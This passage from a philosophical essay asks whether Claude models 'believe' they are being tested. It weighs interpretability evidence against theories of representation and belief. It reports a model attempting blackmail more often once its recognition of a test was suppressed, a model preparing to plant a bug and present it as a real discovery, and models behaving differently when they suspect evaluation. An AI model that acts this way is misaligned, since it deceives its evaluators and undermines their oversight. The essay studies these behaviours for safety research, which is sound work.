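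Researchers could also split the 28 words they removed from Sonnet 4.5 into groups. If removing "testing" and "benchmark" increases blackmail but removing "fake" and "fictional" does not, that would support the belief account.

### Representation, error and belief

A state must represent something to count as a belief. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part's activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

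The evidence about whether a model registers that it is being tested meets the information condition, although the same internal activity also carries information about artificial wording. The removal experiment supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5 uses the information about testing, if something in the 28 directions affected whether the model attempted blackmail. For Opus 4.6, the three manipulations show what changes the state, but they don't show what effects it has.

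Misrepresentation is harder to establish. The two flagged conversations about designing evaluations look like errors if the state means "I am being tested", but the state was correct both times if it means "tests are relevant here". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Šekrst and Geld illustrate it with a state caused both by dogs and by blows to the head. The state might mean "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or "dog or blow to the head" and always be right.

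This is a serious problem for Harding's standard. An observer must know what a state means to recognise an error, but the possibility of error was supposed to help establish that the state means anything. The condition about use may solve this problem. If the state makes the model do something useful only in tests, such as adding the reference code, there is good reason to count its occurrence in a customer session as a mistake.

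Belief requires more than representation. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), and the example satisfies them unevenly:

- *Accuracy.* A model's beliefs should mostly be true on subjects that it can be expected to know about. Measured awareness did not exceed 5% on six of the 16 evaluations, so either Opus 4.6 often fails to recognise a test or the method often misses its recognition.
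- *Coherence.* Beliefs should fit together logically. A model that is confident it is in a test should not also be confident that a customer will act on its answer. The measure counts conversations and does not estimate degrees of belief, so it cannot check this.
- *Uniformity.* The model should represent truth in the same way across subjects. Whatever marks "I am being tested" as true should also mark "Paris is in France" as true. The three manipulations concern only testing.
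- *Use.* The state should guide what the model does. The removal experiment provides some support for this in Sonnet 4.5.

If applied strictly, these conditions would also exclude many human beliefs. People contradict themselves, and nobody knows whether the brain marks a belief about a friend's mood as true in the same way as a belief about arithmetic. Such uniformity would make beliefs much easier to measure, but that is no reason to think every believer has it.

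Another experiment with the lens shows how hard it can be to find a single state that produces all the behavior we would expect from a belief. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" while the model read their question. It then called the language French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. Some of this behavior suggests that the model believed the passage was French, and some suggests that it didn't. Similarly, removing words such as "testing" might change what a model says about being tested without changing other states that affect how it behaves in a test.

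### From a list of concepts to an attitude

A system that "believes it is being tested" has an attitude, belief, toward a whole proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to identify both the attitude and the proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers who know the full proposition still need to identify the attitude, because a system might believe that a war has started, want one to start, or merely suppose for the sake of argument that one has.

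Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. An entry for Opus 4.6 might read "believes with probability 0.8 that this conversation is a test". He presents this as a long-term goal toward which researchers can make partial progress.

The Jacobian lens gives a list of active concepts, which, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges, does not show how they are connected. For example, "fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, when Opus 4.5 read invented search results, and when Opus 4.6 was about to plant a bug in some code and report it as a genuine discovery. The fake thing was the situation in the first case, the search results in the second, and the model's own work in the third.

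Natural language autoencoders produce whole propositions, and sometimes attitudes as well. In the experiment with a formula that rewarded even numbers, they described Opus 4.6 as suspecting that it was being evaluated. But a verbalizer is trained to produce sentences, so the grammar of a description is no evidence that the activation had the same structure. The choice of "suspects" over "believes" or "imagines" could also come from the verbalizer.

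Researchers do seem able to detect the difference between believing something and imagining it. When they showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python, the word "python" rose sharply in the lens. They also used a probe for the real programming language, after removing the directions that the lens reads. The probe's value hardly changed when the model was told to imagine Python, but it did change when the code was actually Python. The same pattern held for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

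A concept can thus be prominent in the lens even when the model has only been told to imagine it. A similar experiment would compare a model told to imagine being tested with one that has good evidence that it is being tested. An internal state that is strong only in the second case would be a much better candidate for a belief than the appearance of the word "test" in the lens.

Chalmers's project assumes that a network's attitudes can be separated into entries. In the late 1980s, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that this might be impossible. A small network can store many facts in one set of weights, with every weight contributing to every fact, so no part of it is the belief that dogs have fur. If Opus 4.6 works like that, a log entry might summarise its behaviour well without corresponding to any state that could cause that behaviour. Swapping "spider" for "ant"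 shows that some contents can be isolated while a model is using them, but it doesn't show how the model stores its knowledge when it isn't using it.

Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. This avoids a dispute about whether AI systems have minds, but it also weakens the claim that a system has a belief. Someone who hears that Claude believes it is being tested will probably imagine more than the kind of state a thermostat has.

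### What the network's history contributes

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that the content of an AI system's states depends on more than what happens inside the system and what the system does. They imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. The bank shows her the network's 150,000 or so connections and every step of the calculation, but she still cannot see why 550 means that she is a poor credit risk. With different training data, the same initial program could have ended up predicting people's political affiliation.

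Cappelen and Dever defend a form of externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on its relations to things outside the system. For SmartCredit, these relations include its causal history. They add that existing externalist theories fit humans too closely and need to be adapted for AI.

On this view, whether a state in Opus 4.6 is about testing depends partly on how the model acquired it. If the state developed from documents about evaluating AI systems, there is good reason to say it is about evaluation, but if it developed because many training prompts were clumsy, it may be about clumsy prompts. The three manipulations don't show how the state developed. Searching the training data might, since Anthropic used such a search to trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty examples.

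A model's training history could also leave it unclear what an internal state is about. A grader scores the model's answers to many of the artificial prompts in training, so the same examples could have produced a state about whether a prompt is artificial or one about whether the answer will be graded.

Critics of externalism can also point out that two networks with identical weights but different histories would respond identically to every prompt. Learning that only one of them has beliefs about testing would therefore not help a safety team predict what either would do. Cappelen and Dever's view is more useful for deciding when a network is mistaken. The calculation behind Lucie's score is the same whether or not 550 is the right number, and the score can be wrong only because it is supposed to be about her credit.

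### Belief as a tool of prediction

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that a system has the beliefs an observer attributes to it if attributing them predicts its behaviour reliably over a wide range of situations. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. The system need not have a separate internal state for each belief.

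An observer who assumes that Sonnet 4.5 believes it is in a test and wants to pass would expect it to refuse blackmail, and to become more willing once it can no longer recognise the test. The 13 attempts in 180 runs support this prediction. To explain the other 167 runs, the observer need only assume that the model wants to avoid doing wrong, whatever it believes about testing.

The result counts against one version of the rival account. If the model had only taken the scenario for fiction, it might have played a blackmailer as it might in a story. Removing "fictional" should then have made blackmail less common, but blackmail became more common. This is weak evidence for the belief account, because the researchers removed both kinds of words together.

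Predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it may not be enough to show that it has them. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. Someone using the intentional stance could predict its replies as well as a person's, although the machine does no reasoning. A language model is not such a machine, because it has to generalise to conversations that are not in its training data. But Block's example shows that we cannot learn how a system produces its behaviour from successful prediction.

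People also adopt the stance readily. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) cite a classic experiment in which people described simple moving shapes as if they had minds, and evidence that even students of AI attribute human-like thought to AI systems, especially when an explanation is in natural language. A sentence from an autoencoder is therefore likely to make the attribution feel natural. To show that attributing the belief improves prediction, an observer should compare predictions based on it with predictions from something simpler, such as a score for how artificial each prompt looks.

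### When two descriptions fit

Even with better experiments, two accounts of an internal state might fit all the evidence. Philosophers have debated this possibility since W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that incompatible translations of a language could fit all of its speakers' behaviour equally well. Beliefs raise the same problem because they produce behaviour only in combination with desires, so different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour.

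Suppose a model refuses a risky action whenever p × c is greater than 3, where p is the probability it assigns to being tested and c is how much it minds failing a test. The model refuses if p is 0.8 and c is 5, and also if p is 0.4 and c is 10, because the product is 4 in both cases. A model that is fairly sure it is being tested and mildly concerned will therefore make the same choice as one that is doubtful but very concerned. Offering the model a prize that depends only on whether the conversation is a test might reveal p. But if the model values prizes less during tests, it could be reluctant to bet on a test for that reason, rather than because it doubts that it is being tested.

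Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's ideas, thought some freedom of this kind was harmless. He compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, since 20 and 68 can both be correct for the same room. Dennett went further and allowed that two observers could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, with no deeper fact to make one of them right. Jacovi and colleagues propose a practical standard that is compatible with these views. They count an explanation as successful if a reasonably long search of further observations finds nothing that contradicts the understanding it produces. By that standard, "believes it is being tested" and "responds to artificial prompts" could both succeed.

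The comparison with temperature is imperfect because a formula converts Celsius into Fahrenheit, so the two readings never disagree, but no formula converts a belief about testing into a response to artificial-sounding prompts. If the state occurs when a customer sends a clumsily worded request, it is mistaken as a belief about testing but correct as a response to the wording. The choice of description also affects how people should judge the model. A model that behaves well because it believes it is being tested is misleading its testers, whereas one that reacts cautiously to odd prompts is not.

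David Lewis doubted that the problem would survive a full account of interpretation. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter has only a person's behaviour, while Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts. Lewis held that if two perfect but conflicting interpretations remained, it would show that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints on a correct one. Internal evidence can rule out some rival interpretations. For example, the weights distinguish the hospital unit from the simpler unit that gives the same outputs.

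Language models are unusually good subjects for this debate because researchers have nearly all the physical facts that Lewis wanted and can rerun the same conversation with one state changed. If two descriptions of a model gave the same predictions for every possible prompt and intervention, anyone who thought only one was true would have to appeal to something else, such as the network's history. But the two accounts of Opus 4.6 give different predictions about a clumsy request from a real customer, so for now the disagreement comes from an ordinary lack of evidence.
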